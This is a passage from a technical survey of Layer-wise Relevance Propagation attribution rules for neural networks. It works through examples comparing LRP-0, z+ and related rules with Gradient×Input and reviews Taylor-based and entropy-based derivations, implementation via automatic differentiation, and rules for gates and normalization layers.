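On the small network, removing x1 turns h1 off, raises h2 to 3 and changes the output from 5 to −3. Removing h1 changes the output to −1, and removing both changes it to −3. The joint contribution of x1 and h1 is therefore 5 + 3 + 1 − 3 = 6, while their joint relevance is 8. For x2 and h2, the joint contribution is −1 and the joint relevance is −3. The two measures are equal for the other pairs, at −2 for x2 and h1 and 2 for x1 and h2. In the two pairs where they differ, removing the input pushes the hidden neuron below zero, where the ReLU cuts off part of the effect.

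The main experiment used the digit network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, trained to 97.71% accuracy on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Xiong and colleagues computed joint relevance with LRP-0 and correlated it with the joint contribution over the whole test set. They compared joint relevance with the sum of the neurons' individual LRP relevances, the drop in the output after removing all the neurons at once (occlusion), and the sum of the neurons' activations.

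They repeated the test on VGG-16 with 100 random photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, using a composite of the flat rule at the input, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε elsewhere. They tested pairs of channels and pairs of clusters. To form the clusters, they sorted the positions in each of two layers into eight groups with similar activations.

| Correlation with the joint contribution | Joint relevance | Summed LRP relevance | Occlusion | Activation |
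|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, pairs of hidden neurons | 0.947 | 0.457 | 0.196 | 0.151 |
| Digit network, one input and two hidden neurons | 0.447 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| VGG-16, pairs of channels | 0.528 | 0.0005 | 0.043 | 0.0005 |
| VGG-16, pairs of clusters | 0.399 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.162 |

The correlation of 0.947 is impressive, but it partly results from the test's setup. In the digit network, the output is a weighted sum of the upper hidden layer, so the joint contribution of a and b is b's weight times the change in b's activation when a is removed. If b stays active, this change is a's contribution to b. LRP-0 assigns the path the same product, apart from the treatment of biases. The test therefore mainly measures how often removing one of 256 neurons switches another on or off, which is probably rare.

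The competing methods were also weak baselines. A sum of individual relevances is large whenever both neurons matter, even if no strong connection links them. Xiong and colleagues chose these methods because none existed for measuring interactions between arbitrary neurons.

The VGG-16 results are more informative because the z+ rule has no such exact relation to the joint contribution. The correlation of 0.528 for channels shows that the path products contain information about which channels work together that the individual relevances almost completely lack. For clusters, simpler scores do almost as well. Each cluster covers a large part of a layer, so most pairs may interact to some degree.

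Joint relevance can also change which features seem important. For a photograph of a bird, the standard heatmap covered the bird broadly, while the heatmap for the most relevant pair of channels concentrated on its head. Picking the most relevant channel in one layer, and then the channel in the next layer that shares the most relevance with it, often misses the most relevant pair, because the first channel may spread its relevance over many channels in the next layer.

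### LRP-0 as Gradient×Input

For LRP-0, the products along the paths simplify. Take a ReLU network without biases and a path from input i through hidden neurons j and k to the output o. Its relevance is

(x_i w_ij / z_j) · (x_j w_jk / z_k) · (x_k w_ko / f) · f

If a hidden neuron is active, its activation equals its pre-activation, so x_j = z_j and x_k = z_k. Each activation in a numerator then cancels the denominator of the share next to it, and the score cancels too. This leaves

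x_i · w_ij · w_jk · w_ko

If any neuron on the path is off, the path carries no relevance.

The product of the weights is also what the path contributes to the derivative. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to x_i is the sum over all paths of the weights multiplied by the slopes of the activation functions. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and 0 when it is off. Summing over the paths therefore gives

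R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

This attribution is called Gradient×Input. The small network has derivatives of 5 and −5 and inputs of 2 and 1, so Gradient×Input gives 10 and −5, the same as LRP-0. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out the equivalence in 2016. Ancona and colleagues generalized it to other activation functions in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

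The result means that LRP-0 contains no information beyond the input and the gradient. It also qualifies the contrast between contribution and sensitivity, because a sensitivity map and an LRP-0 map of the same ReLU network differ only by a factor of x_i at each input. Any weakness in the gradient therefore also affects LRP-0. For example, the gradient of a deep network often changes sign from one pixel to the next, and Gibaru and Nyiri found that the LRP-0 maps of VGG-16 did the same, with half of their relevance negative.

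The equivalence still holds with max-pooling, because a max-pooling neuron passes all its relevance to its largest input, and its derivative is 1 for that input and 0 for the others.

### Biases, other activations and other rules

The equivalence still holds with biases if the denominator includes them, because an active neuron still has x_j = z_j. Each bias receives its value multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. The inputs still receive exactly Gradient×Input, but their relevances no longer sum to the score. In VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the biases received 92% of the score on average, leaving about 8% for the inputs.

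If a program omits the bias from the denominator, the terms no longer cancel completely, and a factor of z_j / (z_j − b_j) remains for each neuron. In the earlier example with a bias of +1 on h1, the derivatives are still 5 and −5, but omitting the bias gave relevances of 12.67 and −5.67.

With other activation functions, x_j no longer equals z_j, so each hidden neuron contributes a factor of g(z_j) / z_j to the path. This ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the point on the curve at z_j. The gradient instead contains g′(z_j), the slope of the curve itself at that point. The two are equal for a ReLU, but for the hyperbolic tangent at z_j = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07. LRP-0 therefore passes relevance through a saturated neuron, whose activation barely responds to its input, even though the gradient there nearly vanishes.

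The ratio and the slope can even have opposite signs. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many recent networks use, the ratio at z_j = −1 is 0.16 but the slope is −0.08. Gibaru and Nyiri compared LRP-0 and Gradient×Input on ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses GELU, and found a rank correlation of only 0.12. Part of the difference comes from normalization layers, where LRP-0 held the standard deviation constant and the gradient did not. When the researchers blurred image patches in order of relevance, LRP-0 predicted the effect on the output better than Gradient×Input (0.216 against 0.063).

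Rules other than LRP-0 also have the form of an input multiplied by something like a gradient. Suppose that a rule replaces each contribution x_i w_ij with x_i w′_ij, and that the modified contributions add up to z′_j. In a ReLU network, the relevance is then

R_i = x_i · G_i, where G_i = Σ_j w′_ij · (z_j / z′_j) · G_j

and G is 1 at the output. The ordinary gradient follows the same recursion with w′ = w and z′ = z.

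For the z+ rule with non-negative activations, w′ keeps only the positive weights. The ratio z_j / z′_j is then the fraction of a neuron's positive input that remains after adding the negative contributions. This fraction is 3/4 for h1 and 5/6 for the output of the small network. The modified gradient for x1 is 2 · 3/4 · 2 · 5/6 = 2.5, and multiplying it by the input of 2 gives the relevance of 5 found earlier.

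Under the z+ rule, negative weights therefore only reduce what passes through a neuron and never change the sign. The modified gradient varies continuously with the input because the ratios depend on the activations, whereas the true gradient of a ReLU network is constant until a neuron switches on or off.

### Jumps at a ReLU threshold

The gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly when a neuron switches on, even though the output doesn't. LRP-0 inherits these jumps. Consider the function

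f = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x1)

with x2 fixed at 1, while x1 rises past 1. Below this threshold, only the second neuron is active and x1 receives all the relevance. Above it, the first neuron is active too, and the derivatives change from 1 and 0 to 2 and −1.

| x1 | f | LRP-0: R_x1, R_x2 | z+: R_x1, R_x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90, 0 | 0.90, 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99, 0 | 0.99, 0 |
| 1.01 | 1.02 | 2.02, −1 | 1.02, 0 |
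| 1.10 | 1.20 | 2.20, −1 | 1.20, 0 |

At the threshold, LRP-0 jumps from (1, 0) to (2, −1). Just above it, at x1 = 1.01, the first neuron's activation and relevance are both 0.01. But its contributions are 1.01 and −1, so its shares are 101 and −100, and its messages are 1.01 and −1. As x1 approaches the threshold from above, the relevance shrinks at the same rate as the shares grow, so the messages stay close to 1 and −1. The z+ rule sends all of the 0.01 to x1, so the newly active neuron has a negligible effect at first.

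Gibaru and Nyiri give a general formula for the jump under LRP-0. When neuron v switches on, the relevance of input i changes by x_i, times the sum of the weight products along the active paths from i to v, times the derivative of the output with respect to v. In the example, this is 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 for x1 and 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1 for x2. The changes always add to zero over the inputs and biases because the score itself doesn't jump. Their size depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron, not on how small the input change is.

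The other rules smooth the transition to varying degrees. Under LRP-γ, x2 has a relevance of −δ / (γ + (1 + γ)δ) when x1 is δ above the threshold. With γ = 0.1, this is −0.09 at x1 = 1.01 and −0.48 at x1 = 1.10, so the change is steep but continuous. LRP-ε spreads the jump over a range about as wide as ε. LRP-αβ with the repair for one-sided neurons is also continuous here, although it was not in the earlier example of a first negative contribution.

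A continuous explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. If we set x2 to 0 in the example, the output rises from 0.99 to 1.98 just below the threshold and from 1.02 to 2.02 just above it, so x2 lowers the output by about 1 on both sides. LRP-0 captures this effect only above the threshold. The z+ rule misses it on both sides, which is why the rule is stable.

Max-pooling causes jumps in relevance under all of these rules. If f = max(x1, x2) and both inputs are close to 1, all the relevance goes to whichever input is slightly larger. A tiny change in the inputs can move the relevance from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

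Gibaru and Nyiri measured the combined effect on VGG-16 by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs. In a typical photograph, the noise switched 176 of the 13.6 million ReLU neurons on or off and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows, while the score moved by about 0.000005. The LRP-0 map changed by a median of 1.5%, measured by the sum of absolute differences, compared with 0.06% for the z+ map and 0.073% for the repaired LRP-αβ map with α = 2. The LRP-0 map thus changed about 25 times as much as the z+ map, although a 1.5% change would hardly be visible in a heatmap.

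### Computing relevance with automatic differentiation

Neural network libraries such as PyTorch already include an efficient backward pass, because training requires gradients. They record the operations performed during the forward pass, then apply the chain rule to them in reverse order, which is known as automatic differentiation. Many LRP rules amount to multiplying an input by a modified gradient, so a program can compute relevance with the same backward pass by changing the function that the library differentiates.

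The change must leave the forward pass alone. For each neuron, the program computes the ordinary pre-activation z_j and the modified one, z′_j, and then passes on

y_j = z′_j · [z_j / z′_j]

The library must treat the bracketed value as a constant when it differentiates. The value of y_j is still z_j, so all activations and the output stay the same. But the derivative of y_j with respect to x_i is now w′_ij · z_j / z′_j, the factor that the rule requires. Multiplying the gradient of the output by the input then gives the relevance.

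For LRP-γ with γ = 1 on the small network, the ratios in brackets are 3/7 for h1, 1/4 for h2 and 5/11 for the output. The modified gradient is

for x1: 4 · 3/7 · 4 · 5/11 + (−1) · 1/4 · (−1) · 5/11 ≈ 3.23

for x2: (−1) · 3/7 · 4 · 5/11 + 6 · 1/4 · (−1) · 5/11 ≈ −1.46

Multiplying by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 6.46 and −1.46, the same values as the message formula. LRP-ε works the same way if z′_j includes the stabilizer. For activation functions other than ReLU, the program must also replace the slope with g(z_j) / z_j, again as a constant. The w², flat and z^B rules don't fit the final multiplication by the input, so the program computes the first layer's messages separately.

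*Always Keep Your Promises* describes how existing software uses this connection. Zennit, a PyTorch library for LRP, attaches functions called hooks to a network's layers so that the backward pass propagates relevance instead of gradients. Users can assign different rules to different layers, but unsupported layer types need new rules, and some networks need restructuring first. LxT, which builds on Zennit, extends this approach to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It needs a patched copy of each supported model, such as Llama, Qwen or BERT.

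*Always Keep Your Promises* introduces DynamicLRP, which makes its own pass through the recorded operations and applies a propagation rule to each one, leaving the gradient computation unchanged. Its 47 rules for basic operations covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks of different types, without model-specific code.

The approach has to recover information that isn't needed to compute gradients. For an addition c = a + b, both derivatives are 1, so PyTorch doesn't store a and b. But a rule that divides relevance in proportion to their absolute values requires them. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the split, using a mechanism called a promise. It continues along the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, then completes the postponed steps.

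Under LRP-0, the modified gradient passes through an addition a + b unchanged to both a and b. The values of a and b aren't needed at this step and enter only in the final multiplication by the input.

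## Attempts to derive the rules from a principle

Most of the rules arose from practical needs, such as avoiding small denominators or producing readable heatmaps. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015; journal version 2017), Montavon, Bach and colleagues called the choice among the rules mainly heuristic and derived several of them from the Taylor expansion. A second derivation, from 2026, uses relative entropy. Both recover the known rules, but the user must first supply a point to expand around for the Taylor derivation, or a set of proportions to imitate for the relative entropy derivation.

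### Expanding around a root

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near some point by its value there plus its slopes multiplied by the distances from that point. If we choose a point x̃ where the score is zero, called a root point, only the slope terms remain:

f(x) ≈ Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

Each term is the relevance of one input. A good root for a photograph of a building would be the same photograph with only the building blurred, so that the difference x − x̃ isolates the building.

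In the small network, f = 5x1 − 5x2 as long as both hidden neurons are active, so every point with two equal positive inputs is a root. For the input (2, 1), the root (1, 1) gives relevances of 5 and 0, and the nearest root, (1.5, 1.5), gives 2.5 and 2.5. Expanding from the origin gives 10 and −5, the LRP-0 result. All three pairs add up to 5 but divide it differently, so the explanation depends on the choice of root.

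Finding the nearest root is also difficult in large networks, because it takes an iterative search that may fail. Montavon and colleagues tried this search on a one-hidden-layer network that outputs about 100 when it detects a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit. The sum of the pixel relevances differed from the output by 24.5 on average, partly because the search stopped once the output fell below a tenth of its original value.

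### One neuron at a time

Deep Taylor decomposition applies the expansion to each neuron separately, where roots are easy to find. Take h1 and suppose for now that its relevance equals its activation, max(0, 2x1 − x2) = 3. While the neuron is active, its slopes are its weights, so the messages are

R_{i←j} = w_ij (x_i − x̃_i)

Any point with x̃2 = 2x̃1 is a root. Different points on this line produce different rules.

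| Rule | Root for h1 | Message to x1 | Message to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 4 | −1 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.29, 0.57) | 3.43 | −0.43 |
| z+ | (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| w² | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| z^B, bounds 0 and 3 | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

To find these roots, we start at the input and move in some direction v until the pre-activation reaches zero. Substituting the resulting root into the expansion gives

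R_{i←j} = (v_i w_ij / Σ_{i'} v_i' w_i'j) · R_j

In the general form of a rule, q_ij = v_i w_ij, so choosing a rule means choosing the direction v. The w² rule uses v = w, which is the shortest path to a root. LRP-0 uses v = x, which shrinks all inputs toward zero together. The z+ rule shrinks only the inputs with positive weights, so the others don't change and receive no relevance.

For the z^B rule, the search moves each input toward the bound that most reduces the pre-activation, which is the lower bound for a positive weight and the upper bound for a negative one. With bounds of 0 and 3, the path for h1 runs from (2, 1) toward (0, 3), where the pre-activation is −3. The pre-activation reaches zero halfway, at (1, 2), because lowering x1 by 1 removes 2 units and raising x2 by 1 removes 1 more. This path explains the rule's numerator, which multiplies each weight by the difference between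 the input and the bound it moves toward.

The derivation assumes that no bias is positive. At the end of the z+ path, only inputs with negative weights remain, so the pre-activation can be positive only if the bias is positive. If h1 had a bias of +2, the path would end at (0, 1) with a pre-activation of 1, and x1 would have to fall to −0.5 to switch the neuron off. Montavon and colleagues kept the biases of their digit networks at or below zero during training. For downloaded image networks, they treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives relevance.

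Two versions of LRP-0 give different messages when the bias is negative. With a bias of −1, h1 has an activation of 2, and the path from the input toward the origin meets a root at (0.67, 0.33). Expanding from this root gives messages of 2.67 and −0.67, which add up to 2 and match LRP-0 with the bias omitted from the denominator. Expanding from the origin gives 4 and −1, which match LRP-0 with the bias included.

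### Choosing among the roots

Montavon and colleagues choose the root mainly by the values the inputs can take. They use the w² rule if any real number is possible, z+ if the inputs come from a ReLU layer and can't be negative, and z^B if the inputs have known bounds. This gives a reason to treat the pixel layer differently from the layers above it. By contrast, they describe earlier propagation methods as applying one rule to every neuron.

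However, restricting inputs to permitted values rarely leaves only one root. The nearest root for h1, (0.8, 1.6), has no negative coordinates, so it is a permitted input even after a ReLU. It is 1.34 away from the actual input, compared with 1.5 for the z+ root. Choosing the nearest permitted root would therefore give h1 the w² messages. Montavon and colleagues use the z+ path partly for convenience, because the nearest root can fall outside the permitted range and the nearest one inside it can be difficult to find. The z+ path always contains a permitted root when the bias isn't positive.

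For some neurons, the range of permitted inputs determines the root. If a neuron only adds non-negative inputs, its total is zero only when every input is zero, so the origin is the only permitted root and relevance is split in proportion to the inputs.

Montavon and colleagues also require an explanation to be consistent: it must conserve relevance and contain no negative values. The w², z+ and z^B rules meet this requirement for the one-layer networks in the derivation, but LRP-0 doesn't. The requirement assumes that no pixel counts against the detected object, which Bach and colleagues had criticized as unrealistic. The requirement also excludes few bad explanations. As Montavon and colleagues point out, even an explanation that gives the whole score to the first pixel is consistent.

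### Treating part of the relevance as constant

So far, the relevance of h1 was equal to its activation. In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues assume that

R_j = x_j · c_j

where c_j is positive and stays approximately constant as the inputs move to the root. The factor then cancels from the shares, and the single-neuron rules apply unchanged.

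Their argument for this assumption starts from the z+ rule in the layer above, which gives

R_j = x_j · Σ_k (w_jk⁺ / Σ_{j'} x_j' w_j'k⁺) · R_k

Here k runs over the neurons that j feeds, and c_j is the sum after x_j. Because c_j combines the activity of many neurons, they expect it to depend only weakly on any one of them. They call this the training-free relevance model.

In the small network, the approximation is poor. Under the z+ rule, h1 receives the whole score, so its factor is f/h1 = 5/3. On the way to the z+ root, x2 stays at 1 while x1 falls from 2 to 0.5. The factor drops to 1.25 at x1 = 1.5 and to 0 at x1 = 1. A network with two hidden neurons is an unfavourable case for an argument that relies on averaging over many, but it shows that the derivation doesn't guarantee a constant factor. If we use LRP-0 at the output instead, the factors are constant while both neurons are active,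 at 2 for h1 and −1 for h2, but the negative factor violates the assumption that the factors are positive.

Montavon and colleagues also trained a small auxiliary network to predict each upper neuron's relevance from the activations below. On a digit network with two hidden layers, the explanations from this trained model looked similar to those from the training-free one. The trained model's relevance totals differed from the network's output by 6.0 on average, while the training-free totals matched it exactly. The z+ and z^B formulas conserve relevance whether or not the factor is constant, so the exact totals don't support the assumption that it is. The similar heatmaps are somewhat better evidence, but only for one small network.

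### Objections to deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found in *When Explanations Lie* that explanations from deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods hardly depended on the parameters of the later layers. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) then looked for the cause in the theory in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the area where the root may lie, because a root for any layer must still lie where the rest of the network keeps the same gradient. This area may be tiny, since the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. In the small network with a ReLU added to the output, the z+ root for h1 lies outside this area because the output neuron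 is off at (0.5, 1).

They then consider roots that stay fixed when the input changes slightly. For such roots, they prove that the recursive procedure reduces to the gradient of the network multiplied by x − x̃, plus the relevance at the root. This is the same as a Taylor expansion of the whole network, so the step-by-step procedure has no advantage over it, although Montavon and colleagues had introduced the procedure partly to avoid relying on that gradient.

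The remaining case is a root that moves with the input. The z+ rule is an example, since its root for h1 is (x2/2, x2). The expansion at the next layer down must then account for how the root moves. Suppose a neuron with activation 3 passes its value straight to the output, and its root is at 1, so its relevance is 2. If the root is fixed, the relevance rises by 1 for every unit of activation. If the root moves twice as fast as the activation, the relevance falls by 1 instead. Both cases have the same root and relevance at the actual input, but the slopes used for the next layer have opposite signs. Because the theory doesn't restrict how the root moves, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it could justify any explanation.

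This conclusion applies to the general definition. The published rules prescribe particular directions and avoid the extra slope term by treating c_j as constant. They are therefore well defined, but they are not Taylor expansions of the actual relevance. Using Taylor's theorem to justify a z+ heatmap depends on the assumption that c_j is constant.

Sixt and Landgraf also object to the claim that non-positive biases make the origin a usable root. With a bias of −1, both the output and the gradient are zero at the origin, so the expansion assigns no relevance. This is a valid objection to expanding the whole network from the origin. It matters less for the single-neuron rules, because their roots lie where the pre-activation reaches zero and they use the slope on the active side.

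Smooth activation functions wouldn't easily solve the problem. They have no sharp boundaries between regions, but each additional layer requires another differentiation, so a network with n layers involves derivatives of order n. According to Sixt and Landgraf, it is unclear how these derivatives behave.

Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots for a ReLU network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at its roots. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region. All four rules tested (LRP-0, LRP-γ with γ = 1, w² and z+) had some roots where the gradient differed from the input's, and for one rule only 38.7% of roots had the same gradient. Some roots produced exactly the same output as the input, so the difference between the two points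 can't account for the score.

A single counterexample refutes a general guarantee, even if it comes from an untrained network. But because this network was untrained, we can infer little from the percentage about trained image networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they have more regions.

Arras and colleagues, whom Sixt and Landgraf quote, had replied to the 2020 finding. They observed that z+ heatmaps highlighted the correct objects in a visual question-answering task, and suggested that the insensitivity to later layers might dominate only in networks with very many layers. Their reply defends how the explanations behave but doesn't address where the roots lie, since a rule can highlight the right object even if its derivation is faulty.

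### Matching a reference by relative entropy

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* does without roots. It compares the messages with a reference, which is a number ρ_ij attached to every connection that carries a nonzero contribution. The comparison uses relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of proportions p differs from another set q:

Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

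Gibaru and Nyiri compare the proportions of the messages at each neuron, p, with those of the reference, q, using a measure that is zero if the proportions are identical and positive otherwise. They multiply this measure by the relevance the neuron passes on, then add up the results across neurons. They look for the set of messages with the smallest total among those that conserve relevance.

They prove that exactly one set of messages reaches the minimum, that the minimum is zero, and that the messages are

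R_{i←j} = (ρ_ij / Σ_{i'} ρ_i'j) · R_j

as long as the sums in the denominator aren't zero. For example, take a neuron with a relevance of 4 and reference values of 3 and 1. Messages of 2 and 2 would conserve relevance but give an entropy of about 0.58. Messages of 3 and 1 give zero.

Zero entropy fixes the proportions in which each neuron's relevance is split, and conservation fixes the total. Together they determine every message, layer by layer from the output down. The two requirements never conflict, so the minimization can satisfy both fully.

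Negative contributions need an extra condition, because proportions can't be negative. Gibaru and Nyiri compare absolute values and separately require the signs of the messages to either all match the reference or all be reversed. With contributions of 4 and −1 and a relevance of 6, both (4.8, 1.2) and (8, −2) have absolute values in the ratio 4 to 1. The sign condition excludes the first and leaves the LRP-0 messages, so the entropy alone doesn't determine LRP-0.

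| Rule | Reference ρ_ij |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_ij |
| z+ | z_ij⁺ |
| LRP-αβ | α · z_ij⁺ / Σ z⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ z⁻ |
| LRPN | the LRP-αβ reference, with α and β set separately for each neuron |

LRPN, which repairs LRP-αβ at neurons with contributions of only one sign, includes the other three rules as special cases. It becomes LRP-0 when α at each neuron equals the sum of the neuron's positive contributions divided by its pre-activation. This gives an α of 4/3 for h1 and 3 for h2. Gibaru and Nyiri also propose setting α to a neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, so that more active neurons send more of their relevance to the inputs that excite them. They take this idea from Hebb's principle, the theory that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together, but describe the link as an analogy.

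The theorem usefully puts these rules in one framework that also covers networks without strict layers. For references without negative values, it fits the earlier picture of a random walk down from the output, since the rule selects the walk whose steps have the reference's probabilities. But Gibaru and Nyiri write that the theorem doesn't select a reference or guarantee a faithful explanation. Any set of nonzero shares can serve as its own reference, even the shares that would give the small network's inputs relevances of 1000 and −995. The theorem nearly restates the general form of a rule, with ρ in place of q.

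It also doesn't fully cover the w² and z^B rules, which can give relevance to an input of zero. Such an input contributes nothing, so the problem excludes its connections.

### Sinkhorn relevance propagation

Gibaru and Nyiri obtain a new rule by comparing the amounts on each connection instead of the proportions at each neuron. The forward contributions usually don't form a conserving flow, because the amount entering a hidden neuron differs from the amount it contributes to the layer above. They therefore use the conserving flow closest to those contributions over the whole network.

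Their example has one input with the value 1, two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and one output. Both weights from the input are 1, and the weights from h1 and h2 to the output are 4 and 1. The four contributions are therefore 1, 1, 4 and 1, and the output is 5. The z+ rule divides the output using only the last layer's contributions, so it sends 4 units through h1 and 1 through h2.

In the Sinkhorn version, sending 4 units through h1 matches the upper connection perfectly but puts 4 units on a lower connection whose reference is 1. If p1 and p2 are the amounts through h1 and h2, the total discrepancy is smallest when

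log(p1/1) + log(p1/4) = log(p2/1) + log(p2/1)

This gives p1² / 4 = p2², so p1 is twice p2. They add up to 5, so h1 carries 10/3 and h2 carries 5/3. The discrepancy, by Gibaru and Nyiri's measure, falls from about 2.55 for the z+ flow to 2.11.

For larger networks, the method assigns each neuron an adjustable factor. The flow on a connection is the reference multiplied by the upper neuron's factor and divided by the lower neuron's. The method adjusts the factors one at a time until every neuron conserves relevance. Sinkhorn iterations, a standard technique for adjusting tables of numbers to match required totals, work the same way. One sweep through the network takes about as much computation as an LRP pass, but the method needs repeated sweeps.

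The result depends on how the network represents its function. If we make h1 nine times as large and divide its outgoing weight by 9, the output stays the same for every input. But the reference on the connection into h1 rises from 1 to 9, and the flow through h1 rises from 10/3 to 30/7, or about 4.29. Under the z+ rule, the flow stays at 4. R-LRP had the same weakness, which is hard to justify in an explanation of what the network computes.

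The Sinkhorn rule with a non-negative reference also satisfies the original theorem. Dividing each reference value by the lower neuron's factor gives a new reference, for which the Sinkhorn flow has zero relative entropy at every neuron. In the example, the upper connections then have reference values of 1.2 and 0.6, which divide the output 2 to 1. The z+ flow and the Sinkhorn flow are therefore both optimal in the first sense, each for its own reference.

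### Axioms as an alternative

Another way to single out a rule would be to list properties that every explanation must have and prove that only one method has them all. Sixt and Landgraf cite the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among cooperating players and is the only method that satisfies its four axioms. They note that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

Sarpong and Commey list several axioms for explanations. Implementation invariance requires two models that compute the same function to receive the same explanation, and the dummy axiom requires an input that never affects the output to receive no relevance. The z+ rule violates both. For example, a network with nonnegative inputs, h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x2 and f = h1 − h2 always outputs x1. When both inputs are 1, the z+ rule assigns the whole score to h1 and then splits it equally between x1 and x2, so x2 receives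 half the relevance although it has no effect. A single neuron that outputs x1 directly computes the same function, but there the rule gives x2 no relevance.

LRP-0 gives relevances of 1 and 0 for both networks. The messages it sends to x2, 1 through h1 and −1 through h2, cancel. The z+ rule can't do this because its messages are never negative, a property that partly motivated its use in deep Taylor decomposition. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and conclude that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

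## Rules for products, attention, normalization and skip connections

The rules for weighted sums work because each input has its own term. Many networks also multiply two computed values, divide a value by the size of its neighbours, or take a maximum. In these operations, the effect of one input depends on the others, so no term belongs to that input alone, and its share of the relevance must be defined differently.

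### Products of a signal and a gate

Recurrent networks such as LSTMs use gates to control what they remember. A gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its inputs and multiplies by a signal s:

y = g · s

Suppose g = 0.5, s = 4, and y = gs is the network's output, so its relevance is 2. The derivative of y is 4 with respect to the gate and 0.5 with respect to the signal, so Gradient×Input assigns each factor a relevance of 2, which doubles the total to 4. Each value makes sense by itself, because setting either factor to zero would remove the whole output, but the two values can't both be shares of that output.

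Euler's homogeneous function theorem gives the size of the error. If multiplying all inputs of a function by t multiplies its output by t^k, then the Gradient×Input values add up to k times the output. A sum without a bias has k = 1, so it conserves relevance. A product of two factors has k = 2, so its relevances add up to twice the output. A function that divides its inputs by their own average size has k = 0, so its relevances add up to zero.

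Two rules for products restore the total.

| Treatment of y = g · s | Gate | Signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All to the signal | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Half to each | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues assigned all the relevance of a gated product to the signal and none to the gate. Their rule treats the gate like a weight, which receives no relevance in an ordinary layer. But the network computes the gate anew for every input, whereas a weight is fixed after training. If a word affects the prediction only by closing a gate, the rule therefore gives it no relevance.

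Giving each factor half the relevance does assign some to the gate. This split also matches the Shapley value if a missing factor counts as zero. The product is then 2 with both factors present and 0 if either is missing, so the factors are interchangeable and each gets 1. However, a gate fixed at 1 still receives half the relevance, even though it changes nothing.

### Normalization layers

Binder and colleagues faced a similar problem with local renormalization, which some older image networks use:

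y_k = x_k / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^c

The constants b and c are positive, and the sum runs over a group of neighbouring neurons, including k. The simplest treatment is to hold the denominator constant and send all the relevance to x_k. This ignores the neighbours, which lower y_k when they are active.

To include the neighbours, Binder and colleagues use a Taylor expansion. They can't take the derivatives at the point where only neuron k is active, because the neighbours' derivatives are zero there. They take them at the actual input instead, which gives

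y_k ≈ x_k / (1 + b x_k²)^c − 2bc Σ_{j≠k} x_k x_j² / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^(c+1)

The first term belongs to x_k, and each neighbour has a negative term that grows with the square of its activation. For example, if b = c = 1, x_k = 2 and there is one neighbour with activation 1, the output is 0.33 and the two terms are 0.40 and −0.11. Dividing them by their sum gives shares of 1.38 and −0.38.

Binder and colleagues tested both treatments by replacing pixels with random noise, starting with the most relevant, and measuring the area under the score curve as the score fell. A smaller area means a better ranking of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, the Taylor rule reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 when they used LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 in the other layers. On ImageNet, it reduced the area by 35.84 with ε = 1 but increased it by 8.47 with ε = 100. The Taylor rule made little difference on ImageNet with LRP-αβ,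 so its benefit depends on the rule used in the surrounding layers.

Transformers use layer normalization, or LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε)

Here ε is a small constant in the network itself. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that Gradient×Input changes the total relevance by a factor of

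1 − var(x) / (var(x) + ε)

For layer normalization, the Gradient×Input scores add up to almost zero when ε is small, by Euler's theorem. For example, if the inputs are 6, 3 and 0 and the network's output is the first normalized value, 1.22, Gradient×Input gives 0.41, −0.41 and 0, which add up to zero.

Ali and colleagues therefore hold the denominator constant. The rest of LayerNorm is linear, so LRP-0 applies:

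R_{i←j} = x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_{i'} x_i' (δ_i'j − 1/N) · R_j

N is the number of values the layer averages, and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. In the example, the contributions to the first output are 6 · 2/3 = 4, −3 · 1/3 = −1 and 0. The relevances are therefore 1.63, −0.41 and 0, which add up to 1.22.

This rule conserves relevance but ignores how an input changes the standard deviation, the kind of effect Binder and colleagues tried to include. RMSNorm is a simpler variant that divides by the root mean square without subtracting a mean. If we hold its divisor constant, each output depends on one input, and relevance passes through unchanged.

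### Holding the attention weights constant

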